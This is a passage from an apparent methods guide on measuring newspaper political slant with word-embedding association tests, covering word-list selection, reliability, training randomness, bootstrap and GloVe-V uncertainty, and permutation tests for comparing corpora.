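"Liberal" and "conservative" also have non-political meanings, as in "liberal arts", "a liberal helping" and "a conservative estimate". In a newspaper with a large business section, the vector for "conservative" may reflect cautious forecasts as much as politics. The plural nouns "liberals" and "conservatives" are safer because they nearly always refer to people. Capital letters also help separate the British party "Labour" from ordinary labour, but many researchers convert all text to lower case before training. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found that changing the capitalisation of a target word can change the size and even the direction of gender bias scores.

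Fixed expressions cause similar problems. Walter and colleagues dropped "Kreuz" ("cross") from their Christian terms because it is part of "Eisernes Kreuz", the Iron Cross, a military decoration. Researchers can check for this by reading a sample of sentences containing each word and looking at the word's nearest neighbours in the vector space.

A governing party is harder to deal with, because it appears near "crisis" and "war" when its ministers have to handle them, and opposition speakers attack it whatever its politics. In the German lists, for example, Walter and colleagues count "Regierung" ("government") as a conservative term from 1949 on, yet by their own division of the periods the Social Democrats led the government from 1969 to 1982 and from 1998 to 2005. In those years, part of the conservatism score reflects how members spoke about a Social Democratic government.

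None of the studies described here measured the size of this effect, but a change of government allows a rough estimate. Suppose party X leads party Y by 0.02 in average score while X governs and by 0.10 while Y governs. If the newspaper's preference stays the same and being in office lowers either party's score by the same amount, then the preference for X is 0.06 and the effect of being in office is 0.04. Both assumptions are debatable, and the vectors from the two periods must also be comparable.

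A plainer mistake is to use the same word as both a target and an attribute. The test then compares the word with itself and records a cosine of 1. If the attribute list has 25 words and cosines are ordinarily about 0.2, one such match moves the word's score by about 0.03, which is as large as some of the scores in the invented newspaper. In the German lists, "Freiheit" ("freedom") is both a communist term before 1949 and a pleasant word, and "Sicherheit" ("security") is both a conservative term and a positive political word in every period. The negative propaganda words include "Kommunist", so communist terms will almost inevitably lie close to that list, whatever the speakers thought of communism.

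Names and slogans also date quickly. Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, built a list of Republican and Democratic word pairs from the tweets of American politicians. One pair is "mcconnell" and "pelosi", who then led their parties in the Senate and the House. Neither does now, so using the same pair on a newspaper from 2026 would compare two former leaders. Updating the names keeps the political role constant but changes the people, so researchers studying several decades have to choose whether to follow the role or the people.

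Gordon and colleagues started the same list with 28 pairs and dropped eight that had terms with no vector: six contained phrases, and two contained a word missing from the vocabulary. The dropped pairs included "gun rights" and "gun control", "pro life" and "pro choice", and "tax reform" and "tax scam", so excluding phrases removed guns, abortion and tax from the test. The 20 remaining pairs include "red" and "blue", and "right" and "left", which are very common words with many other uses.

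One solution is to join phrases into single tokens before training, as Xiao and colleagues did with a phrase-detection program. Each phrase then gets a vector based on its own contexts, though it must occur often enough in the text. Averaging the vectors of the separate words is easier but riskier. The average of "death" and "tax" lies near "death", so "death tax" would look unpleasant even in a newspaper that never criticised the tax.

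Researchers can also replace a missing word. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* allows them to use a similar term, possibly chosen by cosine similarity, or a different pair. But if the similar term is chosen using the vectors under test, the list depends partly on the corpus, and two newspapers may get different tests. When comparing newspapers, it is better to keep only words that pass a minimum count in both, and to publish the excluded words.

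### Where published lists come from

The standard study of word lists is by Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds* ("seeds" are the words on a list). They collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced their origins. Many papers used more than one source:

| Source of the lists | Papers (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Extracted from a corpus | 7 |
| Reused from earlier bias research | 7 |
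| Borrowed from the social sciences | 6 |
| Chosen by hand | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and lexicons | 3 |
| Crowd-sourced | 2 |
| Taken from population data | 2 |

In several papers they couldn't work out which list went with which experiment, and in one they never found the full list.

To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They trained word2vec vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, repeating the training on 20 random resamples of each collection. They then measured how close each of six published lists of female terms lay to the average of the unpleasant words from the 2017 study. The lists gave consistent results for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so some showed no significant difference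 between the genres and others showed a much larger one.

Part of this spread comes from lists that hardly represent the same concept. One begins with "woman", "women" and "she", and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". Careful researchers would not treat these as interchangeable, so the experiment probably overstates the disagreement between sensible lists, but it is still a fair warning about published lists.

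Antoniak and Mimno also propose a measure of coherence. They find the direction from the average vector of one list to the average vector of the other, rank the whole vocabulary along it, and take the difference between the two lists' mean ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. On Wikipedia text, career and family words scored 0.93. Two lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05, as might be expected, since "harris" and "robinson" are on both. Lists of politicians' surnames can also overlap, because both American parties have members of Congress named Johnson.

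A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because it can show that two lists differ but not that they differ in the way the researcher intended. In *New York Times* text, a list starting with "mile" and "yards" scored 1.000 against a list starting with "example" and "instance". Each word also helps set the direction along which it is then ranked, which inflates the scores of short lists. Leaving each word out of the average before ranking it would remove that advantage.

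The more similar two word lists are, the harder they are to separate. For artificial lists of nouns from Wikipedia, the similarity of two lists correlated at −0.67 with how well a single direction captured the differences between their paired words. This is a problem for political contrasts because newspapers mention rival parties in the same stories, which makes the parties' vectors more similar.

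van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the whole study without the original code and confirmed most of it, including the large variation among female lists. The relation between similarity and a single direction was weaker than it first looked. It held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. More similar lists had lower coherence in every corpus. The team also published a toolkit that runs these checks on any lists and vectors.

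Improving a word list can remove a finding. Mukherjee and colleagues found significant gender bias in German when they translated WEAT with Google Translate, but not when they used human translations, gendered forms and extra words from native speakers. They generally treat larger effect sizes as a sign that human translations are better. That is a dangerous rule for choosing lists because it favours the words that produce the most bias.

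### How consistent the words are

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) applied methods from psychological testing to these measures. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on two Reddit forums, AskScience and AskHistorians, and on Wikipedia articles. For each combination of algorithm and corpus, they trained 32 models that differed only in their random starting point. They scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother", using three rules: the difference in cosines, RIPA, and a count of male-leaning and female-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours.

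Scores were mostly stable across the 32 models. Most words had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between repeated measurements, above 0.6. With word2vec on Wikipedia, 0.01 percent of 10,000 frequent English words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary, which includes infrequent words. Singular gender pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more stable than plural ones. If the same holds for political words, "liberals" will have a somewhat noisier score than "liberal", although its meaning is clearer.

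The three scoring rules gave less consistent results. Their scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, so they largely identified the same words as leaning male. But for most individual words, the rules gave different patterns of change in the score from one gender pair to another. The training algorithm accounted for 43 percent of the variation in agreement across gender pairs, and the corpus for under 3 percent.

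The most relevant test for word lists is internal consistency. Du and colleagues took six lists of eight words from the 2017 study, including maths, arts, career and family, and computed Cronbach's alpha, a statistic designed for questionnaires, treating each word as a question and each gender pair as a respondent. Alpha is high if the pairs that give "algebra" a more male score also give "geometry" a more male score. Most lists passed the usual threshold of 0.7, but the maths list was much less consistent on AskHistorians than on AskScience. Historians may well use two of its words, "numbers" and "addition", mainly for the size of armies and in the phrase "in addition", though Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

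An alpha of 0.7 is a low threshold, since with eight words it requires an average correlation of only about 0.23 between them. Alpha also ignores constant differences, so it could be high even if "algebra" leaned male and "addition" leaned female for every gender pair. Gender is also a favourable case because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, politics has few pairs as well aligned as "he" and "she". Du and colleagues did not examine validity, which is whether a consistent score measures bias at all.

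### Borrowed lists and long lists

Using the pleasant and unpleasant words of the 2017 study unchanged removes the analyst's discretion and makes the results easier to compare with earlier work, but the words are poorly suited to parliamentary speech. The German translation used by Walter and colleagues includes "streicheln" ("to caress") and "erbrechen" ("to vomit"), which are unlikely to come up often in parliament. The unpleasant words that do come up, such as "Armut" ("poverty") and "Gefängnis" ("prison"), name things that parliaments legislate on.

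Using very long word lists is another way to limit the analyst's choice. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) used 15,635 positive and negative terms from 17 existing sentiment lexicons. A single odd word has little effect in a list that long, but a bias shared by many of the words remains. If the negative terms as a group are more common in stories about crime and illness, using thousands of them will give a precise but biased result. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (2022) looks for an ideological dimension without any keyword list. Someone then has to interpret that dimension, so the method still requires judgement, but after the analysis instead of before it.

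For most studies of slant, a reasonable compromise is to run the test twice, once with a borrowed word list and once with a list written for the corpus. If the results disagree, checking the individual words should show why.

### Testing a list before trusting it

The researcher should fix the word lists before computing any party's score, and write down the concept, the source of each word, the minimum count and the rule for missing words. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying lists until one gives a significant result.

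The next checks don't involve the parties. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026), which applies a version of WEAT to individual social media users, balances the lengths of its lists, uses frequent words where possible, removes near-duplicates and ambiguous items, and records how many words remain. It also computes the cosine between the averages of the two attribute lists. A cosine close to 1 means the lists barely differ in these vectors. Researchers can legitimately remove a pleasant word at this stage because it is far from the other pleasant words, but not because it is close to party Y.

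After the main test, the researcher repeats it, leaving out a different word each time. In the invented newspaper, the parties' average scores differ by 0.075. The difference is 0.057 without party X's name and stays between 0.055 and 0.097 across all eight possible deletions, so no single word is responsible for the result. If the difference had fallen to 0.01 without one leader's name, the finding would be about that leader rather than the party. The attribute words need to be tested the same way.

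Dropping single words doesn't show how much the result depends on the whole selection, so the next step is to draw many random sublists. Suppose the researcher collects 40 pleasant and 40 unpleasant words, then runs the test 1,000 times, each time on a new random draw of 20 words from each list. When each draw takes half the words, the spread of the differences in average score is about the same as the standard error of the full-list result, which is how much that result would vary between different pools of 40 words of the same kind. Smaller draws overstate the uncertainty, and larger ones understate it. Since all the draws come from one pool, Antoniak and Mimno's advice to try independently made lists still applies.

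Control lists provide the missing comparison. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added theirs, the words nearest to "priest" were mostly neutral words about people, which were closer than the religious stereotypes. A test of two parties also needs control contrasts, such as food words against transport words. Lists of random words are too easy to beat, because their averages lie close together and can't produce large scores. Antoniak and Mimno's method makes coherent artificial lists by taking a random word and its nearest neighbours. A few hundred pairs of these lists, matched to the real ones in length and word frequency, show how far apart the two parties lie on contrasts unrelated to approval.

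The published result should include the score of each word, the range over the sublists, the share of draws in which the sign reversed, and the differences on the control contrasts. If party X scores higher in 930 of 1,000 draws, the choice of pleasant words matters little. But if food and transport words separate the parties just as widely, the result is poor evidence that the newspaper favors party X.

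## Training the vectors: how much of the score belongs to the text

Two researchers can use the same newspaper and the same word lists and still get different scores, because each must first train the vectors. They may choose different algorithms and settings. The training program also uses random numbers, and the archive may lack some of the newspaper's articles.

### Settings that change the vectors

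Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained both GloVe and word2vec on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with the same vocabulary, window and number of dimensions. The WEAT of science and arts words against male and female terms gave an average effect size of 1.14 with GloVe and 1.35 with word2vec. Across 2,000 randomly generated sets of words, the squared correlation between the two algorithms' effect sizes was 0.80, so about a fifth of the variation in one algorithm's effect sizes was not explained by the other's.

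The window sets how many words on each side count as neighbours. *Word Embeddings*, a guide for political scientists by Arthur Spirling and Pedro Rodriguez, illustrates this with "cows eat grass" and "lions eat meat". With a window of one word, cows and lions look the same, because both stand next to "eat". A window of two also includes "grass" and "meat", which distinguish them. In the headline "Labour leader accused of lying", a window of two around "Labour" includes "accused" but not "lying". Narrow windows mostly capture a word's grammatical role, which the names of rival parties share, and wider ones capture topics. Measuring slant probably requires wider windows, though they also pick up more of the subject matter. Du and colleagues' reliability study used each program's default window, 5 for word2vec and 15 for GloVe, so some of the apparent difference between the algorithms may be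 due to window size.

Most researchers use between 50 and 450 dimensions. Vectors with too few dimensions can't keep different meanings apart. According to *Word Embeddings*, tasks that depend on meaning improve until about 200 or 300 dimensions and very little after that. But extra dimensions make it easier for the model to fit chance patterns in the text. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) credits Yin and Shen with describing this, for word embeddings, as a trade-off between bias and variance. Vectors trained on a small newspaper may therefore need fewer dimensions than vectors trained on a web crawl.

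A word gets a vector only if it appears in the training text at least as often as the minimum word count. Du and colleagues set this minimum at 5, and Brunet and colleagues set it at 15. A rare word, such as a backbencher's surname, stays on the list with a poor vector if the minimum is low and is removed if it is high.

*Word Embeddings* is reassuring about most of these choices. Its published abstract reports that results are generally robust to the window, the dimensions and the use of pre-trained vectors, for political corpora of various sizes and in several languages. Spirling and Rodriguez judged the models by which words were placed close together and by whether people preferred those words to ones that other people suggested. These tests don't show whether a WEAT result would hold under different choices, because two models can give similar results over thousands of words and still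 differ on a gap of 0.075 between eight of them.

It is safest to choose the settings before looking at any party's score. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* does this for historical newspapers. It trains each candidate model five times, lists every word's 20 nearest neighbours in each run, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the lists, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in them. (Two lists of 20 with 15 words in common score 15/25, or 0.6.) It also checks whether misspelt words, which are common in scanned newspapers, have vectors close to those of their correct forms. It then uses only the model that does best on these checks to measure bias.

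### The random start

Training twice with the same settings gives different vectors, because the starting values are random and word2vec also draws random words for contrast. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random values, doesn't always prevent this, since many programs still give different results unless they run on a single processor thread.

Brunet and colleagues trained ten GloVe models on each of two corpora, changing only the seed. These are the average effect sizes, with the standard deviation across runs:

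| Corpus | Science / arts, male / female | Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 976 million tokens | 1.14 ± 0.12 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |
| Simple English Wikipedia, 17 million tokens | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

The last cell is the most worrying for studies of slant because 17 million tokens is a realistic corpus size for a small newspaper. If scores across runs are normally distributed, about three in ten runs would show weapons as more pleasant than instruments. The *New York Times* results vary much less, but a standard deviation of 0.12 is still large enough to mislead anyone who compares single runs. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.17, so two newspapers with the same underlying score could come out 0.3 apart.

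This is the easiest kind of uncertainty to reduce. *Word Embeddings* recommends training ten models and averaging the measure of interest, which would cut the standard deviation from 0.12 to about 0.04. Downloading published vectors only hides the uncertainty, because everyone gets the same answer from the same single training run.

Du and colleagues tried to explain why some words' gender scores vary more between seeds than others. Properties of the words and the scoring rule together accounted for 33 percent of the variation in reliability, the training algorithm for 18 percent and the choice of corpus for about 1 percent. (Their three corpora all had more than 100 million tokens, so the 1 percent says little about small ones.)

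### Resampling the documents

A newspaper archive is one set of articles out of many that the same journalists might have written. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, asked how much word similarities depend on the particular set. They used six fairly small corpora: the sports and music sections of the *New York Times* for 2000, two Reddit forums, and the opinions of two American federal appeals courts. For each corpus and each of four algorithms, including GloVe and word2vec, they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

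| Setting | Documents in each run | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All, in the same order | The algorithm's own randomness |
| Shuffled | All, in random order | The above, plus document order |
| Bootstrap | The same number, drawn at random with replacement | The above, plus which documents are present |

Because documents are drawn with replacement, some appear several times in a run and about 37 percent don't appear at all. Antoniak and Mimno then took 20 query words per corpus and computed the standard deviation of each word's cosine similarity to other words across the 50 models.

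Shuffling added almost no variation beyond that in the fixed setting. Bootstrapping increased variation for every algorithm, though less for one based on a factorised table of PMI values, whose results already varied a lot. Results also varied more for smaller corpora, and when corpora were resampled by whole documents instead of by sentences. A long court opinion may contain nearly all the uses of a defendant's name, so whether the name appears much in a resample depends on that one document. Similarly, if all of a minor politician's mentions are in two articles, about 14 percent of bootstrap copies will contain neither.

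The lists of nearest neighbours show how this affects interpretation. In one bootstrap run on the Ninth Circuit's opinions, the words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". In another they included "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday". No word appeared in the top ten in all seven runs that the paper prints. Two readers who each had only one model, from different runs, could have written confident but quite different accounts of how the judges think about pregnancy.

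WEAT should be steadier than a list of neighbours because it averages many cosines, which partly cancels independent errors. But an error in the vector of a party's name affects its cosines with all 25 pleasant words, so averaging over those words does little to remove it.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over bootstrap samples and found that about 20 were enough for a stable average. Suppose the gap between the parties in the invented newspaper averages 0.075 over 20 bootstrap models, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The uncertainty due to the choice of articles is then 0.03, which gives a rough 95 percent interval from 0.015 to 0.135. Dividing 0.03 by the square root of 20 would understate this uncertainty, because training more models doesn't add articles to the archive.

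Resampling single articles may also understate the uncertainty in scores for news text. A scandal produces dozens of articles, and a bootstrap that draws them separately will nearly always keep some. Drawing whole weeks would leave the scandal out more often, and so better show what the score would have been without it.

### Tracing a score to its articles

The bootstrap measures how much the articles matter as a group, while Brunet and colleagues' main contribution was a way to find the individual articles behind a score. The obvious method is to delete an article, retrain and compare, but nobody can retrain a model 1.4 million times. (The effect of one article would also disappear in the variation between seeds.)

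They estimate the effect instead. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of the tables for the individual articles, so deleting an article means subtracting its counts. The method holds the neighbour vectors and the constants at their trained values and calculates how the vector of each test word in the article would move:

new v(k) ≈ v(k) − H(k)⁻¹ g(k)

Here g(k) is the change in the slope of GloVe's error for word k caused by removing the article's counts, and H(k) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves. The vector of a word whose error curves sharply, usually a frequent word, hardly moves. The article's contribution to the effect size is the change when it is recomputed with the new vectors.

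To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues deleted whole sets of articles and retrained. The predicted and actual effect sizes had a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in every configuration, although the method underestimated the largest changes. The results for the *New York Times* science and arts test are striking:

- Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, 0.07 percent of the total, reversed the sign of the effect size.
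- Removing the top 10,000, or 0.7 percent, reduced the word2vec effect size from 1.35 to 0.11, even though GloVe had picked the articles.
- Removing 10,000 articles at random, which they did six times, never changed the result significantly.

The test is therefore robust to random gaps in an archive but very sensitive to selective ones. The figure of 0.07 percent makes it look more fragile than it is, because most of the 1.4 million articles have almost no influence on this test, and the 1,000 are a much larger share of the articles that do. But gaps in newspaper archives are often selective. A database may leave out the opinion pages, agency copy or one year's election supplement, and any of these could contain many of the influential articles.

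Most of the influential articles affected the score in the direction one would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, strengthened the association between science and men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. A few articles had puzzling effects, such as a Long Island events guide that mentioned a women's science group but still strengthened the association with men.

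So many of these articles concern astronomy because "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words. Rarer words moved further when articles were removed, with a squared correlation of 0.83 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. In a test of two parties, the names of the least-mentioned politicians would be similarly sensitive. Listing and reading the 50 most influential articles would be a good habit for studies of slant, since it shows whether a score comes from editorials, court reports or the racing pages.

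### GloVe-V: uncertainty from sparse counts

A bootstrap requires many rounds of training. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues get an interval from a single trained GloVe model. Their method, GloVe-V, uses the same simplification as Brunet and colleagues and freezes the neighbour vectors u(l) and the constants b(k) and c(l) at their trained values. For one word k, such as a politician's surname, the GloVe equation becomes

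log X(k, l) − b(k) − c(l) = v(k) · u(l) + error

Each distinct word l that occurs near the surname gives one equation. The only unknowns are the coordinates of v(k), so this is an ordinary regression with the neighbour vectors as predictors and v(k) as the coefficients.

The regression uses GloVe's own weights, f(X) = (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for anything higher. A neighbour that occurs 10 times gets a weight of 0.18, which amounts to assuming that its error has 5.6 times the variance of one that occurs 100 times. The trained v(k) is then the weighted least-squares estimate, and standard regression theory supplies its covariance matrix:

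Σ(k) = σ²(k) [sum over l of f(X(k, l)) u(l) u(l)ᵀ]⁻¹

The error variance σ²(k) is the weighted sum of the squared errors, divided by the difference between the number of distinct neighbours and the number of dimensions. Each additional neighbour adds to the sum in brackets, which reduces the uncertainty. If one surname has four times as many neighbours as another, and the neighbours are of the same kind, its standard errors are about half as large.

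The last step carries this uncertainty into a cosine or a bias score. The delta method works out the gradient g(k), which is how much the score changes when each coordinate of v(k) changes slightly, and combines it with the covariances:

variance of the score ≈ sum over words of g(k)ᵀ Σ(k) g(k)

The formula has no terms linking one word with another because GloVe-V assumes that their errors are independent. A researcher can also draw a few thousand random vectors for each word from its estimated distribution and recompute the score each time. For the effect size d this is the better route. The delta method's intervals are symmetric and can extend past 2, which d cannot. (The appendix also seems to have a slip in the derivative of d, dividing by the standard deviation to the power 5/2 where the calculus gives 3.)

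The method only works for words with more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. On the *New York Times* corpus, 36 percent of the vocabulary qualifies with 300 dimensions and 96 percent with 50. The method also treats the neighbour vectors as known, which ignores their uncertainty. Finally, its error term combines error from the limited amount of text with error from the limited number of dimensions, because a few hundred dimensions could not reproduce the table of counts exactly even with unlimited text.

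### Surnames and gender in historical American English

Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to texts from 1900 to 1999 in the Corpus of Historical American English, which includes fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers. One test compared how close Asian and white surnames were to 20 words that describe people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Earlier studies had used short lists of common Asian surnames. Vallebueno and colleagues added names from immigration records of 1910 to 1940, which contain more than 1,300 distinct surnames.

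More frequent surnames had a stronger anti-Asian association, so using only common surnames exaggerated it. The most frequent names tended to belong to historical figures such as Mao, who are not typical. Studies of political parties face the same problem, because a list limited to famous politicians measures how a newspaper treats the most newsworthy people.

When Vallebueno and colleagues estimated the anti-Asian association separately for each decade, they found no significant trend. They suggest that other researchers check published trends of this kind the same way.

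They also ran three gender tests from the 2017 study. The effect size was largest for the career and family test. It was significantly larger than for maths and arts (p < 0.001) but not for science and arts (p = 0.11), so the ranking of the top two could be due to sparse data. Since d measures separation and not strength, even the significant difference doesn't show that the corpus is more strongly biased about careers than about maths.

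### Four kinds of uncertainty

Vallebueno and colleagues compared GloVe-V with a document bootstrap by computing standard errors for the cosines of 1,600 random word pairs. This required training 100 more models, each of which took about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores. The GloVe-V errors depended more on word frequency, and neither method always gave larger errors. A rare word that many articles use in the same way has a small bootstrap error, because its counts are similar in each resample, but a large GloVe-V error, because those counts are low. A word that is very common in a few articles can have a large bootstrap error and a small GloVe-V error.

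They prefer GloVe-V for significance tests, on the grounds that the embedding is a model of co-occurrence counts and not of collections of documents. That is a sound statistical reason, but the methods answer different questions:

| Source of uncertainty | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Permuting or resampling the word lists | Is the difference consistent across these words, and would similar words show it? |
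| Sample of documents | Bootstrapping the articles | Would the result hold if the newspaper had printed a somewhat different set of articles? |
| Sparse counts | GloVe-V | Are there enough co-occurrences to locate these words precisely? |
| Random seed | Retraining on the same text | Would the same program give the same answer again? |

The question about articles is usually the one that matters for a claim about a newspaper's slant, because a slant should last longer than one month's news. GloVe-V is more useful for deciding which politicians the newspaper mentions often enough to include. None of the four methods accounts for the choice of window size or number of dimensions, so researchers have to vary those separately.

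The uncertainties also overlap, so adding them would count some of the variation twice. For instance, each bootstrap model normally starts from a new seed, so the bootstrap spread already includes variation from retraining. If the bootstrap standard deviation is 0.03 and retraining on the full text gives 0.01, the articles alone account for √(0.03² − 0.01²), or about 0.028.

### What the algorithm adds

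All these methods ask how far a score might move by chance, but training could also push scores consistently in one direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this for gender with word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. Their RIPA score has a known value if the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly, so they could calculate from the counts what each word's score should be and compare it with the score from the vectors. The table gives average scores, ignoring whether they lean male or female:

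| Words | Number | From the counts | From the vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen", "dad") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse", "housekeeper") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral, sampled at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

On average, word2vec left neutral words no more gendered than they were in the text. Because most of the vocabulary is neutral, Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't systematically change the gender association of most words. For stereotyped words, it amplified the association by more than three quarters. Individual words varied a lot around these averages. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047 (negative scores are female), "doctor" moved closer to zero, and "architect" switched from slightly female to slightly male.

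The calculation from the counts relies on two estimated constants, so the exact size of the amplification is uncertain. The contrast between the groups is more reliable, because an error in the constants would rescale the count-based scores of all three groups.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the amplification by second-order similarity, the closeness that comes from sharing neighbours. "Nurse" may occur near "she" only somewhat more than near "he", but it also shares neighbours with other words that lean female, and compressing the table into a few hundred dimensions moves all these words closer together. Brunet and colleagues saw the same mechanism when some of the articles that most influenced the score contained none of the science or arts words on the lists, only synonyms.

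This sensitivity to shared neighbours is useful for studying slant, but it means the size of a score no longer corresponds to anything a reader would see in the text. If one newspaper links a party with corruption slightly more often than another does, the vectors may show a much larger difference. Publishing the co-occurrence ratio next to the WEAT result would show how much of that difference is present in the raw co-occurrence counts.

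### Vectors from somewhere else

Published vectors look attractive because training on a single newspaper is difficult. *Word Embeddings* found that they correlate highly with vectors trained on the Congressional Record, and that people rate the nearest neighbours from published vectors about as highly as words suggested by other people. Published vectors may be the better choice for a general picture of what political words mean.

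Pretrained vectors can't measure the slant of a particular newspaper, because they weren't trained on its articles. Suppose a researcher looks up two parties' names in the word2vec vectors trained on Google News and runs a WEAT to compare the *Washington Post* with the *Washington Times*. The party names and the pleasant and unpleasant words have the same vectors for both newspapers, so the two scores are identical. They describe Google's collection of news at the time of training, and wouldn't change if one of the newspapers started calling a party corrupt.

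A compromise is to start from published vectors and continue training on the newspaper, much as van Loon and colleagues did when they trained a shared Twitter model further on each city's tweets. This needs less text, but the resulting vectors mix the newspaper's usage with that of the original corpus. The vector for a party that the newspaper mentions thousands of times will move well away from its starting point, while the vector for a party mentioned 30 times will barely move, so that party's score will mostly reflect the original corpus. Two newspapers that rarely mention the party will then seem to agree about it. Running the same test on the starting vectors shows how much of each score was present before training on the newspaper.

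## Comparing political corpora: news, parliaments and encyclopedias

To compare the slant of two newspapers, a researcher trains one set of vectors on each, runs the same test with the same word lists on both, and takes the difference between the results. In the invented newspaper, party X's words scored 0.075 higher than party Y's on average. If the gap in a rival newspaper is 0.045, the first newspaper seems to favour party X by 0.03 more than its rival does. (The raw gap suits this purpose better than the effect size d, which can be the same for a faint association and a strong one.)

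### Why the vectors need no alignment

Each training run has its own arbitrary axes, so the coordinates of "Labour" in one newspaper's vectors cannot be compared directly with its coordinates in the other's. This does not affect WEAT, which only measures angles between words in the same set of vectors. Turning every vector in the earlier toy example by 90 degrees would move "rose" from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and "love" from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), but their cosine would still be 24/25, or 0.96.

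Comparing a word's vector in one corpus directly with its vector in another requires aligning the two embedding spaces. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, made this comparison between the left-wing HuffPost and the right-wing Breitbart. They expected the vectors of biased words to differ more between the two outlets than those of neutral words, but found no statistically significant support for this.

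Shifting a set of vectors changes their cosines, which depend on where the origin is. In the toy example, adding 10 to the first coordinate of every word moves "rose" to (14, 3) and "filth" to (7, 4), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.95. Real vectors from different corpora can be off-centre by different amounts. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, therefore subtracted the average vector from each set and divided every dimension by its standard deviation before comparing two Chinese encyclopedias. Subtracting the average is a sensible precaution, but dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify because the axes are arbitrary. A rotated copy of the same vectors would give different cosines after the division.

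### Matching size, period and topic

The two corpora should be about the same size. Brunet and colleagues' test of instruments and weapons gave a large effect size on the *New York Times* and almost none on the Simple English Wikipedia, which is 57 times smaller. The smaller corpus probably had too little text to produce reliable vectors for these words, so the gap is unlikely to reflect different attitudes to weapons. A researcher with unequal archives can draw random articles from the larger one until the token counts match, and average the results over several draws.

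The archives being compared should cover the same dates. If one covers a party's years in government and the other its years in opposition, the difference between their association scores will include the effect of holding office.

Topic is harder to match. A financial newspaper and a tabloid will use different words about the same politicians because they cover different parts of their work. The researcher can keep only the stories that both newspapers covered, which makes the comparison fairer but narrower. This removes slant in Hayakawa's sense of leaving facts out, such as when a newspaper ignores one party's scandals. It is therefore worth testing both the full archives, which include the choice of stories, and the shared stories, which show how differently the newspapers write about the same events.

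### When only one result is significant

Suppose that resampling the articles gives each newspaper's gap a standard error of 0.03. The first newspaper's gap of 0.075 is 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.012. Its rival's gap of 0.045 is 1.5 standard errors away, with a p-value of 0.13. Only the first gap is significant at the 5% level, but this doesn't establish that the rival is unslanted or that the two newspapers differ.

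But the difference between them is 0.03, with a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.042. Two newspapers with identical slant would show a difference at least this large about half the time (0.7 standard errors from zero, p = 0.48). WEAT's usual p-values don't test this difference, since each measures how consistently the party labels sort the words within one newspaper.

### Shuffling articles between newspapers

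A permutation test can check the difference directly by shuffling articles instead of words:

1. Train vectors on each newspaper and compute the difference between the two gaps.
2. Put all the articles in one pool and deal them at random into two piles as large as the original corpora.
3. Train new vectors on each pile and compute the difference again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 199 times.
5. Count the shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one in either direction, add one for the real division, and divide by 200.

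If 95 of the 199 shuffles produce a difference of 0.03 or more, the p-value is 96/200, or 0.48. Each shuffled pile contains articles from both newspapers, so the shuffles show how much two corpora can differ when the split is unrelated to the newspaper. This variation includes the effect of each training run's random start, which the word-based test does not account for. Every difference has to come from the same number of runs. Averaging ten runs for the real newspapers but using single runs for the shuffles would make the test too conservative.

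Randomly assigning single articles to two groups breaks up the coverage of a scandal, just as resampling single articles does. If the archives cover the same dates, the researcher can instead toss a coin for each week to decide whether the two newspapers swap all their articles from that week. This keeps each scandal's coverage together and ensures that both groups cover the same dates.

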